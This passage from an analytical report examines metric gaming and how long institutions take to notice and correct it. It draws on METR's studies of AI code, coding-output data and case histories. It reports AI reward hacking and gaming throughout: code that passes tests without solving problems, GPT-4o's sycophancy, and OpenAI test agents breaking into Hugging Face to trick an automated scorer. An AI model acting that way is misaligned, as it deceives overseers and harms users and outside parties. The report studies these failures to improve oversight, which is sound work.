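The rival explanations would still need checking. An advertisement can lead to a purchase months later, so the analyst should follow both groups for longer than a week. Holdouts are also noisy. In the first example, the true number of purchases could easily lie anywhere between about 1,100 and 2,900 because of chance alone. Holdouts also don't measure whether the people who bought the shoes were glad they did. The problem is much older than AI. If a shop hands out coupons at its own till, nearly everyone who uses one was already going to buy something. A system that gets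 steadily better at finding such people would be new. Even then, an advertiser with a holdout could catch the problem and stop paying, which is how ordinary gaming ends.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Programmers check code with automated tests, and AI developers use tests to train and score models. But code can pass every test and still be hard to read, break something else or ignore a project's conventions, all of which matter to the maintainers who decide whether to accept a proposed change.

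METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two standards twice. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the tests in 38% of attempts. Researchers then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was good enough for a project to accept without further work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with 1.3 hours for the original maintainers to do a task from scratch.

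The agent's work was useful but unfinished. Four passing submissions is a very small sample, and the reviewers were METR's own staff, who knew an AI had written the code. The agent never saw the tests, so it can't have tailored its code to them directly. The gap might come from general training on tests, which METR notes has become popular, or from instructions that didn't make every requirement clear.

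The second study is larger and better. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects and had them review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and addressed issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code with tests. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also included 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

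After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with maintainers. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. They also reject some human code that passes tests, but the adjustment accounts for this, so it doesn't explain the remaining gap.

Did the gap grow as models improved? METR estimated how much faster test scores rose than maintainer scores, in percentage points per year.

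| Changes included | Widening of the gap per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All three projects, five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Same, but only models that led the field at release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx (a documentation tool) | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) | −12.1 | 10.0 |

The gap seems to have widened overall, but the evidence is weak, as METR acknowledges. Most of the trend disappears when the sample is restricted to leading models, which removes only GPT-5, whose code quality was notably worse than that of the Claude models. In scikit-learn the gap narrowed, though not by enough to rule out chance. People could cite Sphinx alone to support the gradual-failure story, or scikit-learn alone to argue against it.

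The reasons for rejection are more informative than the trend line. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, test scores rose a lot, but so did the number of changes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem, as one would expect if training had improved performance on the metric more than on the goal. The next model, Claude Opus 4, passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues, up from 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Many issues moved from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. A gap can therefore widen while the failures in it become less serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality.

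Calendar time is also a rough substitute for optimization pressure, because newer models differ from older ones in size, data and many kinds of training, and METR didn't know how hard each developer had trained on tests. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

The maintainers' verdict is a good but imperfect independent measure. They couldn't run the usual automated checks, and the models got a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the code after comments. METR suggests that better prompting might remove many of the problems, in which case part of the gap would be due to a missing stage in the process. OpenAI has pointed out that tests from real projects can also be too strict, because their writers wanted to check one particular change and not every valid solution. Overly strict tests can't explain METR's gap, since METR assumed that maintainers would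 reject anything that failed the tests. When METR checked a small sample, the tests had wrongly rejected valid code for only one of 27 issues.

This gap could close in two ways without the code getting better. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. Developers may also train models on the verdicts of AI judges that score readability and style. A maintainer who relies on the same judge would then no longer be an independent check. A repeat of the study should therefore include the same human-written changes, to see whether maintainers still accept 68% of them.

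### More code, but few more releases

Accepted code is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at each stage from lines of code to finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

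The paper's headline result is that AI tools raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. The 180% combines the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Agents that work alone can't publish releases, so they can only add to the commit figure. A fair comparison leaves them out, and the difference is still large, with roughly 140% more commits and 30% more releases.

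| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete (2022) | Agents working alongside developers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The table shows only that people produce much more at the start of a process than at the end. This looks like a gap between a metric and its goal, but no one has shown that anyone trained these tools to maximize commits or lines of code. A manager who rewarded staff for commits would create that gap.

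Demirer and colleagues think the cause is a bottleneck. Someone has to review each change, combine it with others and decide when the software is ready, and AI hasn't sped up those jobs as much. They model each stage as a mixture of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort added to it, and estimate that the two are poor substitutes. If u is the amount arriving, relative to before, and human effort stays the same, a standard function with their estimates gives

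output = (0.75 × u⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

At u = 1 the output is 1. As u grows without limit, the output approaches 1.59, so even an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by no more than 59%. If we start from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines and apply the formula once per stage, we get increases of about 55% in files changed (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects worked on (14%) and 9% in releases (10%).

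The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but the researchers chose its two parameters to match these five figures. Inflated numbers at the first stage could produce a similar curve. For instance, AI tools are known to write long-winded code, which would raise the line count without adding anything useful. Demirer and colleagues reply that this can't account for the drop between commits and releases, because code length doesn't affect either count. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the extra commits were worth making. Some loss between stages also appears when developers adopt non-AI coding tools, so the pattern isn't new.

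The two generations of tools show something like a trend, but it differs by stage. With autocomplete, pull requests rose by about 0.3% for every 1% rise in commits. With agents they rose by 0.6%, so that part of the gap narrowed. The gap between pull requests and releases widened, because releases rose by about 0.9% for every 1% rise in pull requests with autocomplete, but by only 0.3% with agents. From commits to releases overall, the figure fell from 0.28% to 0.19%, a change well within the statistical uncertainty. This pattern fits the researchers' view that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process as agents take over more of the earlier stages, and gaming wouldn't obviously produce it.

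Delay may explain some of the difference too. The effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, and large projects can take longer than 30 weeks to publish anything. Release counts are also a crude measure of benefit. If a developer publishes as often as before but each release contains twice as many useful features, the count shows no gain, and it wouldn't show a fall in quality either.

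Estimates of the rise in activity also depend on the method. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6% in total. That study and the one by Demirer and colleagues measure different things, and early adopters of a new agent may gain more than most. But if activity rose by only 3.6%, the resulting gap would be too small to worry about.

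The last stage is use of the software. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four online stores and tracked how much people used them in their first three months.

| Store | New applications per month | Early use of each month's new applications |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | From 30,000–50,000 before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly flat |
| Google Play | From 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 in mid-2026, after years of decline | Roughly flat |
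| Chrome Web Store | From about 5,000 in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026 | Falling, as before 2025 |

The fourth store, SourceForge, showed no surge in new software. On Apple's store, the share of new applications that got fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

This is the software result that comes closest to showing a missing benefit, and a backlog of code reviews can't explain it, because these applications had already come out. They may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time to spend on their phones, so a better application could replace a worse one without raising total use. Demirer and colleagues doubt that this happened on any scale, since applications that people preferred should at least have got past ten ratings. But they can't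 tell low quality from slow discovery, and their data leave out the software that companies write for themselves. Following the 2025 applications for two or three years would help, because their use should eventually catch up with that of earlier ones if the problem is slow discovery but not if they are worse.

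## Measuring how long gaming takes to be noticed and reversed

Gaps like these show that a metric and a benefit have diverged, but not how long the divergence lasts. The correction time measures this duration, from the start of gaming to its reversal. Calculating it only requires subtracting the first date from the second, but in most real cases people dispute at least one of them.

### Four dates to record

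Suppose the insurer releases a retrained claims agent on 1 March, and it starts closing some valid claims with a polite reply and no payment. On 1 June a claims handler describes the problem in an email to her manager. On 1 August the managers agree the problem is real. On 1 October they release a version that pays these claims, and follow-up calls confirm customers are getting their money. The correction time is seven months, with three months from release to detection and four from detection to repair.

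| Date | What counts | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The first day on which logs show the exploit | Using the day someone noticed it |
| First internal warning | The earliest record of an employee describing the problem | Leaving out warnings that were vague or came from junior staff |
| Acknowledgement | The day people with authority accept that the problem is real | Waiting for a press release |
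| Repair | The day the independent measure recovers | Using the day the institution announced a fix |

When an outsider notices the gaming first, the detection period ends with the outsider's warning. The analyst also records how much longer the institution took to find out for itself.

Detection and repair need to be timed separately because the same total delay can have different causes. If the insurer took six months to notice the gaming and one to reverse it, the likely problem is opacity, since people acted once they could see what the agent was doing. If it noticed within a month and took six more to reverse it, the likely problem is incentives, since someone knew but the company valued closing tickets more than getting customers paid. Better monitoring would help with opacity but do very little about incentives.

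Neither inference is certain. Detection can be slow because nobody looked, and repair can be slow because the fault is hard to trace. The acknowledgement date helps explain a slow repair. A long wait between warning and acknowledgement suggests disbelief or reluctance, while a long wait after acknowledgement may just be engineering work. If the gradual-failure story is right, both detection and repair will get slower.

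### Keeping the open cases in the average

Suppose the insurer knows of five exploits. It reversed three of them after 2, 5 and 9 months. It has still not reversed the other two after 14 and 20 months. The median for the reversed cases is 5 months, which is misleading because it leaves out the two longest cases.

Medical researchers usually use the Kaplan–Meier method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and the same method can handle gaming that is still uncorrected. Each time a repair happens, the analyst multiplies the estimated share of cases still uncorrected by the fraction of open cases that were not repaired at that time.

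| Month | Open cases just before | Repaired | Share still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The median is 9 months, the first month in which this share falls to half or less. That is nearly twice the median for the repaired cases alone.

With these five cases, the analyst could get the same answer by sorting them and taking the middle one. The method is more useful when some open cases are recent. Suppose the insurer also knows of an exploit that started four months ago and is still running. It counts as an open case at month 2 but drops out of the calculation before month 5, because nobody knows yet whether it will last that long. The shares become about 83%, 63% and 42%, and the median stays at 9 months. Leaving the new case out would waste information, and treating it as permanently unrepaired would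 overstate how long repairs take.

The method assumes that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to how soon someone will repair them. If the insurer stops tracking exploits it has given up on fixing, the estimate will be too short. Five cases are also too few to rule out a true median of two months, or one of several years.

### The cases nobody has noticed

Both medians leave out exploits that nobody has noticed. Estimating how many there are requires examining a group of cases much more closely than usual, without choosing them because they look suspicious.

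*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) studies a case where this happened by accident. After the energy company Enron collapsed in scandal in late 2001, suspicion fell on all clients of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. These clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully, as did journalists and investors betting that share prices would fall. The paper counts frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny can't have deterred them.

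If Andersen's clients had been committing fraud as often as other companies, the harder search must explain any excess found among them. Suppose searchers exposed fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients and at 1% of other companies. Normal scrutiny would then catch at most a third of frauds, and probably less, because even the harder search must have missed some. In the real data, the best estimate of the share caught was also about a third, at 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), although other definitions of misconduct gave figures as high as 52%.

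Andersen's clients may have been worse than other companies to begin with. Earlier accounting research that compared similar firms found no difference, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Many of the cases are also allegations that companies settled before any verdict.

If the insurer's institution were as good at noticing exploits as these companies' auditors were at noticing fraud, its five known cases would imply ten more unnoticed ones. If all ten had been running for longer than nine months, only 3 of 15 exploits would have ended in repair. The share still uncorrected would never fall below 80%, so the median time to repair could not be calculated.

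The one-third figure comes from executives who were hiding things from auditors, so it doesn't apply directly to AI systems. The insurer can estimate its own figure with random audits if the auditors also use the logs to date the start of each exploit they find. If they find 12 exploits and staff had already reported 4 of them, the insurer is noticing about a third. Researchers could also copy the design used by Dyck and colleagues. If a scandal at one AI vendor led all its customers to inspect their systems, researchers could compare the number of exploits found with the number known at similar companies that used other vendors.

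### How long institutions take without AI

An AI system's correction time is slow or fast relative to how long people take to correct each other. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members every two years about cases in which employees stole from or cheated their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years.

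The median fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 16, then 14, then 12, where it stayed in the 2022, 2024 and 2026 editions. If AI leads only to ordinary gaming, we would expect a similar pattern.

How long a fraud lasts depends on who commits it and how it comes to light. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Automated monitoring caught frauds after a median of 7 months and tips after 12, while frauds that came to light through the police had lasted 24. ACFE recommends active monitoring partly for this reason, though the durations may differ because the methods catch different kinds of fraud. The figures for rank are probably more relevant to AI, because they suggest that misconduct lasts longest where the fewest people can question it. An AI agent that nobody reviews may therefore be more like an executive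 than an ordinary employee.

The survey covers only frauds that somebody detected and a fraud examiner investigated, so the true median time to detection is probably longer. It also doesn't measure how long the problem takes to fix after detection. Firing a thief usually ends a theft, but metric gaming is often legal, happens in plain view and earns money for the institution. People may therefore notice gaming sooner than fraud but take longer to stop it.

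Volkswagen's emissions software shows how long gaming can go undetected when the people who understand the system want to hide it. From late 2008, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The test result was the metric for the intended benefit, cleaner air. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University who had measured exhaust on the road reported that one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update that didn't fix the problem. It admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015, and a US court approved a plan to buy back or modify the cars in October 2016. Detection took about five and a half years and happened only because researchers measured emissions independently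 of the official test. Reaching a court-approved remedy took about two and a half years more, over half of it before Volkswagen admitted the deception.

At US veterans' hospitals, gaming continued for years after it was noticed. The Department of Veterans Affairs judged its hospitals partly by how long patients waited for an appointment. Some schedulers made the wait look shorter, for example by entering the first free slot as the date the patient had wanted. The department's inspector general reported inaccurate waiting times in 2005, and in April 2010 a senior official sent managers a memo listing the tricks. The department then set a demanding target of 14 days. The practice became a national scandal only in the spring of 2014, when the inspector general found that a sample of 226 veterans in Phoenix had waited an average of 115 days for a first primary-care appointment, while the hospital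 had reported 24. In June 2014, nine years after the inspector general's 2005 report, the department removed the 14-day target from staff appraisals.

The department had a written list of the exploits for four of those nine years, so opacity can't explain the delay. As with CompStat, many people inside the institution knew about the false records and had reasons not to correct them. It would be alarming if an AI system went uncorrected for nine years after a clear warning, but this case shows that such a delay can happen without AI.

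### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 seems very fast by comparison. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

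By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a stopgap and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the earlier version by Tuesday 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day. By these dates, the correction took about five days.

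The first warning came before the release, so noticing the problem took none of the five days. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it, but later called this the wrong decision. The informal judgement of testers, whom the model wasn't trained to please, turned out to be a better independent measure than the trial, which counted much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

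Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Three of them said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, the company overrode a specific warning, not just a vague unease. Users in the trial had also been more likely to return to the new version every day, and by then the product team cared a great deal about that figure.

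It is also unclear when the problem began and when it was fixed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was itself one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. In March, executives had begun receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no one else ever had. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August, so the correction took more than four months if counted from late March. During 2025, the reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but we can't tell from a list of cases how many a different version would have prevented.

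OpenAI released both versions in the same spring, and they had the same fault to different degrees. Within days it withdrew the one that users found absurd, but the milder one remained the default for months.

### A harmless fault that took four months to trace

Slow repair doesn't always point to bad incentives. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that nobody had any reason to keep. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The increase didn't look alarming, so OpenAI left it. It returned to the problem when a later model, GPT-5.4, used such words even more.

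The cause was a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first clearly saw the pattern. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also had the habit and needed a separate instruction to suppress it.

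People could see this fault in any answer that contained it, but finding the cause took time. This suggests adding a fifth date to the four for AI systems, the day someone identifies the cause, because opacity can slow a repair long after everyone has noticed the problem. Low priority also explains part of the delay, since mentioning a goblin in a metaphor does little harm. A company in more of a hurry might have traced the cause in weeks.

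### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook's case is closer to that of the veterans' hospitals. In January 2018 the company changed the ranking of its News Feed, the stream of posts that users see, to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change would strengthen friendships and improve well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to show how the company turned this goal into points. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. According to the documents, the company also made the change because comments and other kinds of engagement had been falling, and it feared that people might eventually leave.

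Tests in August 2018 showed that the ranking change had helped the business by slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users. But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that the ranking rewarded divisive posts, and Facebook's own data scientists warned of unhealthy effects on politics and news. By April 2019, company researchers were reporting that the change had led one Polish party to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%.

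Detection therefore took about six months, compared with 12 months in the fraud survey. Repair took much longer. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts through long chains of reshares. In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed a related boost for civic and health content, and early tests suggested that this reduced false material. Staff wanted to extend the fix to other content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but said the company wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced the interactions metric. Facebook didn't announce wider tests of giving less weight to comments and shares on political posts until August 2021, about three years after the first surveys.

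Of these cases, this one comes closest to a step in Christiano's story, because the company considered the faulty metric itself when deciding whether to fix it. But the people who made that decision understood the trade-off and could have chosen differently, so the case is good evidence of an incentive problem and weak evidence of lost control. A former employee told the reporters that the platform had grown too complex for the company to foresee how the change might backfire, which suggests the system was opaque, but staff still found the problem within months.

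Facebook disputes how much harm the change did. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The dates show how long the company took to act on its own researchers' concerns, even if the extent of the harm is unsettled.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concluded that most of their effort went into convincing the automated scorer that they had earned their answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports their finding that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

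| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Activity leading up to the incident begins |
| 8 July | The core of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
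| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the core attack to trace it to its own agents, or seven to twelve weeks counting from May. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

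OpenAI went public a day after it had the evidence, so most of the delay was in detection. This is much more consistent with opacity than with reluctance. But stopping one attack doesn't repair the tendency behind it. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks (exploits of a training reward) it has observed. Like the insurer's median, that figure leaves out cases that haven't been detected.

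### Why these cases don't show a trend

It is tempting to line the cases up by date and conclude that correction is getting faster.

| Case | Start to first warning | First warning to repair | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' hospitals | Unknown | 9 years | Whether dropping the target was enough |
| Volkswagen | 5½ years | 2½ years | When insiders first objected |
| Facebook | 6 months | Nearly 2 years for a partial fix | Whether the company ever finished |
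| GPT-4o | Warning preceded release | 5 days after release, or until August | Which version counts as the start |
| Goblins | Unknown | 4 months | Whether a later model counts as the same fault |
| Hugging Face | 8 days at most, or up to 11 weeks | 2 days to stop the attack | Whether the attack began in May or July |

The conclusion doesn't follow, because these cases are famous and failures become famous by being visible. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, and Hugging Face could see that someone was in its systems. An insurance agent that politely underpays people who don't know what they are owed would leave no such obvious signs. The problem in the milder version of GPT-4o was only slightly harder to see, which seems to be why it took months to repair instead of days.

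Start dates are unreliable even in incident databases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 164* dates the Facebook case to 1 October 2018, nine months after the ranking change and later than the surveys in which users first complained. With that date, the problem would appear to have been detected before it began. Outside researchers also have trouble dating the effects. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that political scientists studying a surge in the sharing of local Republican posts thought the ranking change might explain it, but found it "difficult" to be sure what had caused the shift in late 2018.

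A rise in the number of exploits can also make detection look faster when it isn't. Suppose half of all exploits take 6 months to notice and the other half take 24. If new exploits appear at a steady rate, the ones people notice this month will have gone unnoticed for 15 months on average. Now suppose the number of new exploits doubles every year. The slow exploits people notice this month began two years ago, when fewer exploits were appearing, while the quick ones began only six months ago. About 74% of this month's discoveries will be quick ones, and the average will fall to about 11 months, although nobody has got better at noticing. AI use is growing fast, so this bias could easily hide a real slowdown in detection.

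Finally, a month of gaming by an agent can affect far more decisions than a month of gaming by a person. The insurer's agent makes 60,000 decisions a month. If a human claims handler makes 1,000, a month-long exploit by the agent can affect as many decisions as that handler makes in five years. OpenAI took only five days to correct GPT-4o, but hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

### Data that would show a trend

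A useful record would cover every known exploit at a group of institutions, including those not yet fixed, and would give the earliest and latest plausible dates for each event. The GPT-4o entry would then put the start between late March and 24 April 2025, and an analyst could check whether a conclusion holds at both ends of the range. Each entry should also state who noticed the problem, how many decisions it affected, and how hard the institution was pushing the metric, since a flat trend in the time taken to notice and reverse gaming means little unless that pressure was rising.

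Random audits would have to supply part of the record, and auditors would have to put the same effort into them each quarter. If auditors search harder every year, they will find more old exploits, and correction will seem to be slowing down. The insurer could also measure detection time by creating exploits itself, so that it knows when each one started. An auditor would set up dummy customers with valid claims, have a modified copy of the agent close their tickets without paying, and count the days until someone reported it. No real customer would lose money. Because staff might get better at spotting dummy customers, the auditor should change the details each time.

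The analysis should group exploits by when they started and follow each group for the same length of time. Any exploit that began this summer and is already known was noticed quickly, so comparing this summer's known cases with those of 2024 would show an improvement even if detection had not become faster. Comparing the share of each group that the insurer corrected within six months of the start avoids this bias, provided that exploits discovered late are added to the group for the period in which they began. Figures for recent groups will remain provisional until the audits have had time to find the exploits that everyone else missed.

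A shortage of cases makes it hard to detect changes in correction time. Under standard assumptions, an analyst would need about 65 repaired cases in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the median correction time between two periods, at the usual 5% significance level. One insurer is unlikely to have that many, and the public record of AI gaming has only a handful with usable dates. Companies would therefore have to pool their cases, including embarrassing ones that never became public.

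The same institutions should also record how long they take to correct gaming by their own staff, because general changes such as budget cuts would slow correction for both the staff and the agent. If correction slowed only for the agent, separate times for detection and repair would help explain why. If only detection took longer, that would suggest the systems were becoming harder to understand. If only repair took longer, the case would look more like Facebook in 2020, where people knew what was wrong but the metric was too valuable to give up.

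## Checking whether corrections last and what they cost

The insurer's correction ended on 1 October, when follow-up calls confirmed that customers were getting their money. Suppose that in December the agent starts asking people with valid claims for documents they have already sent, and closes the ticket when they don't reply. Under the method used so far, the insurer would record one correction completed in seven months and start timing a new exploit from zero. Customers would instead see an agent that began denying them money in March, stopped for two months and then started again.

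Quick repairs can also mislead because companies tend to make the ones that require little sacrifice. An insurer might fix every fault it can fix without losing anything, but never attempt a repair that would cut the number of tickets it closes by a third. Statistics on correction time would show that fault as still open, but not that the repair had become too great a sacrifice to consider.

### Recurrence, withdrawal and drills

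To check for recurrence, the insurer calculates what share of its repairs fail within a fixed period, say 12 months. It has to decide in advance what counts as the same problem. Counting only identical exploits will nearly always give a rate of zero, because engineers usually block the exact behaviour they have seen, while counting any new exploit will give a rate close to 100%. A workable rule is that a problem has recurred when the same kind of customer loses the same benefit while the same metric rises, as happened with the December trick.

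If 4 of 10 repairs fail, the recurrence rate is 40%, though with so few repairs the true rate could be from about 17% to 69%. The insurer should leave out repairs less than 12 months old, since they haven't had time to fail. It should also note how often it retrained the agent during the period, since a year without failures is weak evidence that a repair has held if the agent wasn't retrained.

Withdrawal cost is what an organization loses if it stops using a system while its rivals carry on. Suppose replacing the agent with staff would cost the insurer $3 million a year, and slower service would cost it another $5 million in profit as customers left for faster competitors. Withdrawing alone would then cost $8 million. If every insurer withdrew at once, customers would have no faster company to go to, and the cost would be closer to $3 million. The $5 million difference is due to competition,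 and it should grow if Christiano's story is right. The insurer could estimate this competitive loss by withdrawing the agent from one region for a few months and comparing customer losses there with those in similar regions.

A rising withdrawal cost isn't necessarily bad. If the agent learns to pay valid claims within a day, both the insurer and its customers will lose more if it is withdrawn. The analyst should therefore compare the company's loss with the change in customers' results on the independent measure. A system is worrying if the company would lose too much by withdrawing it but customers would be no worse off without it.

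In a drill, people run the function without the system for a set time. The insurer might switch off the agent in one randomly chosen office for a week each quarter and record the backlog, the share of correct decisions and how many days staff take to reach their normal pace. Counting coalitions, as Moon and Boudreaux propose, can identify who has the power to order a withdrawal, and a drill can test whether staff could carry out that order. Because drills also preserve the skills they measure, an office that has practised will do better than one that hasn't, so the insurer should choose a different office each time.

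A drill can replace only part of the agent's work. The agent makes 60,000 decisions a month and a human handler makes about 1,000, so replacing it fully would take 60 more handlers. The 15,000 agent decisions that already go to a reviewer account for 30% of the money at stake, and the staff's own decisions account for 60%. With 15 more handlers, people could make the decisions covering 90% of the money and leave the agent tasks such as changing addresses. An institution that finds full withdrawal too expensive may still be able to afford this.

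### What happens after the first patch

Experiments can measure recurrence much faster than institutions can. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a training method in which an adversary searches for answers that score undeservedly well on a grading rubric. The method adds criteria to block each exploit and then lets the adversary attack again. In 247 of 293 cases (84%), the adversary found a new exploit after the first patch. A second round of patches dealt with these too. Repair raised the share of tasks on which the honest answer led from 0.1% to 33%, but it still didn't lead on most tasks.

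In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings that were closer to real institutions. They based 32 of these on real regulations, leaving out the amendments that later closed a loophole. They trained a language model to score well under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes, and wrote a new rule to block each successful exploit. In the historical settings, the model rediscovered loopholes matching about 61% of the real amendments. New loopholes kept appearing because each new rule redirected the search towards subtler ones.

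This resembles the gradual-failure prediction that later exploits will be harder to see. But the experiment's design encouraged this result, because a strategy earned extra reward for beating the best score so far, and the scoring stayed the same throughout. A real regulator could change what it rewards, as Cursor's engineers did when they began counting invalid commands as failures.

Restricting what an agent can reach seems to work better than adding rules. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents still completed about 83% of their tasks. The most effective single measures were protecting the evaluation from interference and limiting access to files. This is good evidence that a correction can work without much loss of performance. But the benchmark compares agents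 with and without the protections rather than following them over time, so it can't show whether agents trained for another year in the hardened environment would find a way around it.

### The benchmark that replaced SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks are a well-dated example, from outside the laboratory, of flaws returning after a correction, although only some of those flaws involve gaming. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, the source of the issues in METR's study of maintainers, because the original SWE-bench contained many unfair tests. It had engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding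 evaluations*, led the company to withdraw that recommendation in July, less than five months later.

Three different issues were involved. Some tests were faulty and rejected correct work or accepted incomplete work. The tests for one Verified problem accepted only code containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. An agent that fails such a test hasn't gamed anything. Contamination occurs when a model has seen the problems or their solutions during training. It inflates the score, but it can happen without the developer or the agent trying to cheat. Gaming occurs when the agent gets credit during the test without solving the problem, for example by copying the published fix.

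| Problem | SWE-bench and its Verified subset | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | At least 59.4% of 138 audited problems | About 30% of 731 tasks |
| Contamination | Every model tested recalled some fixes or problem details | Fewer and milder cases |
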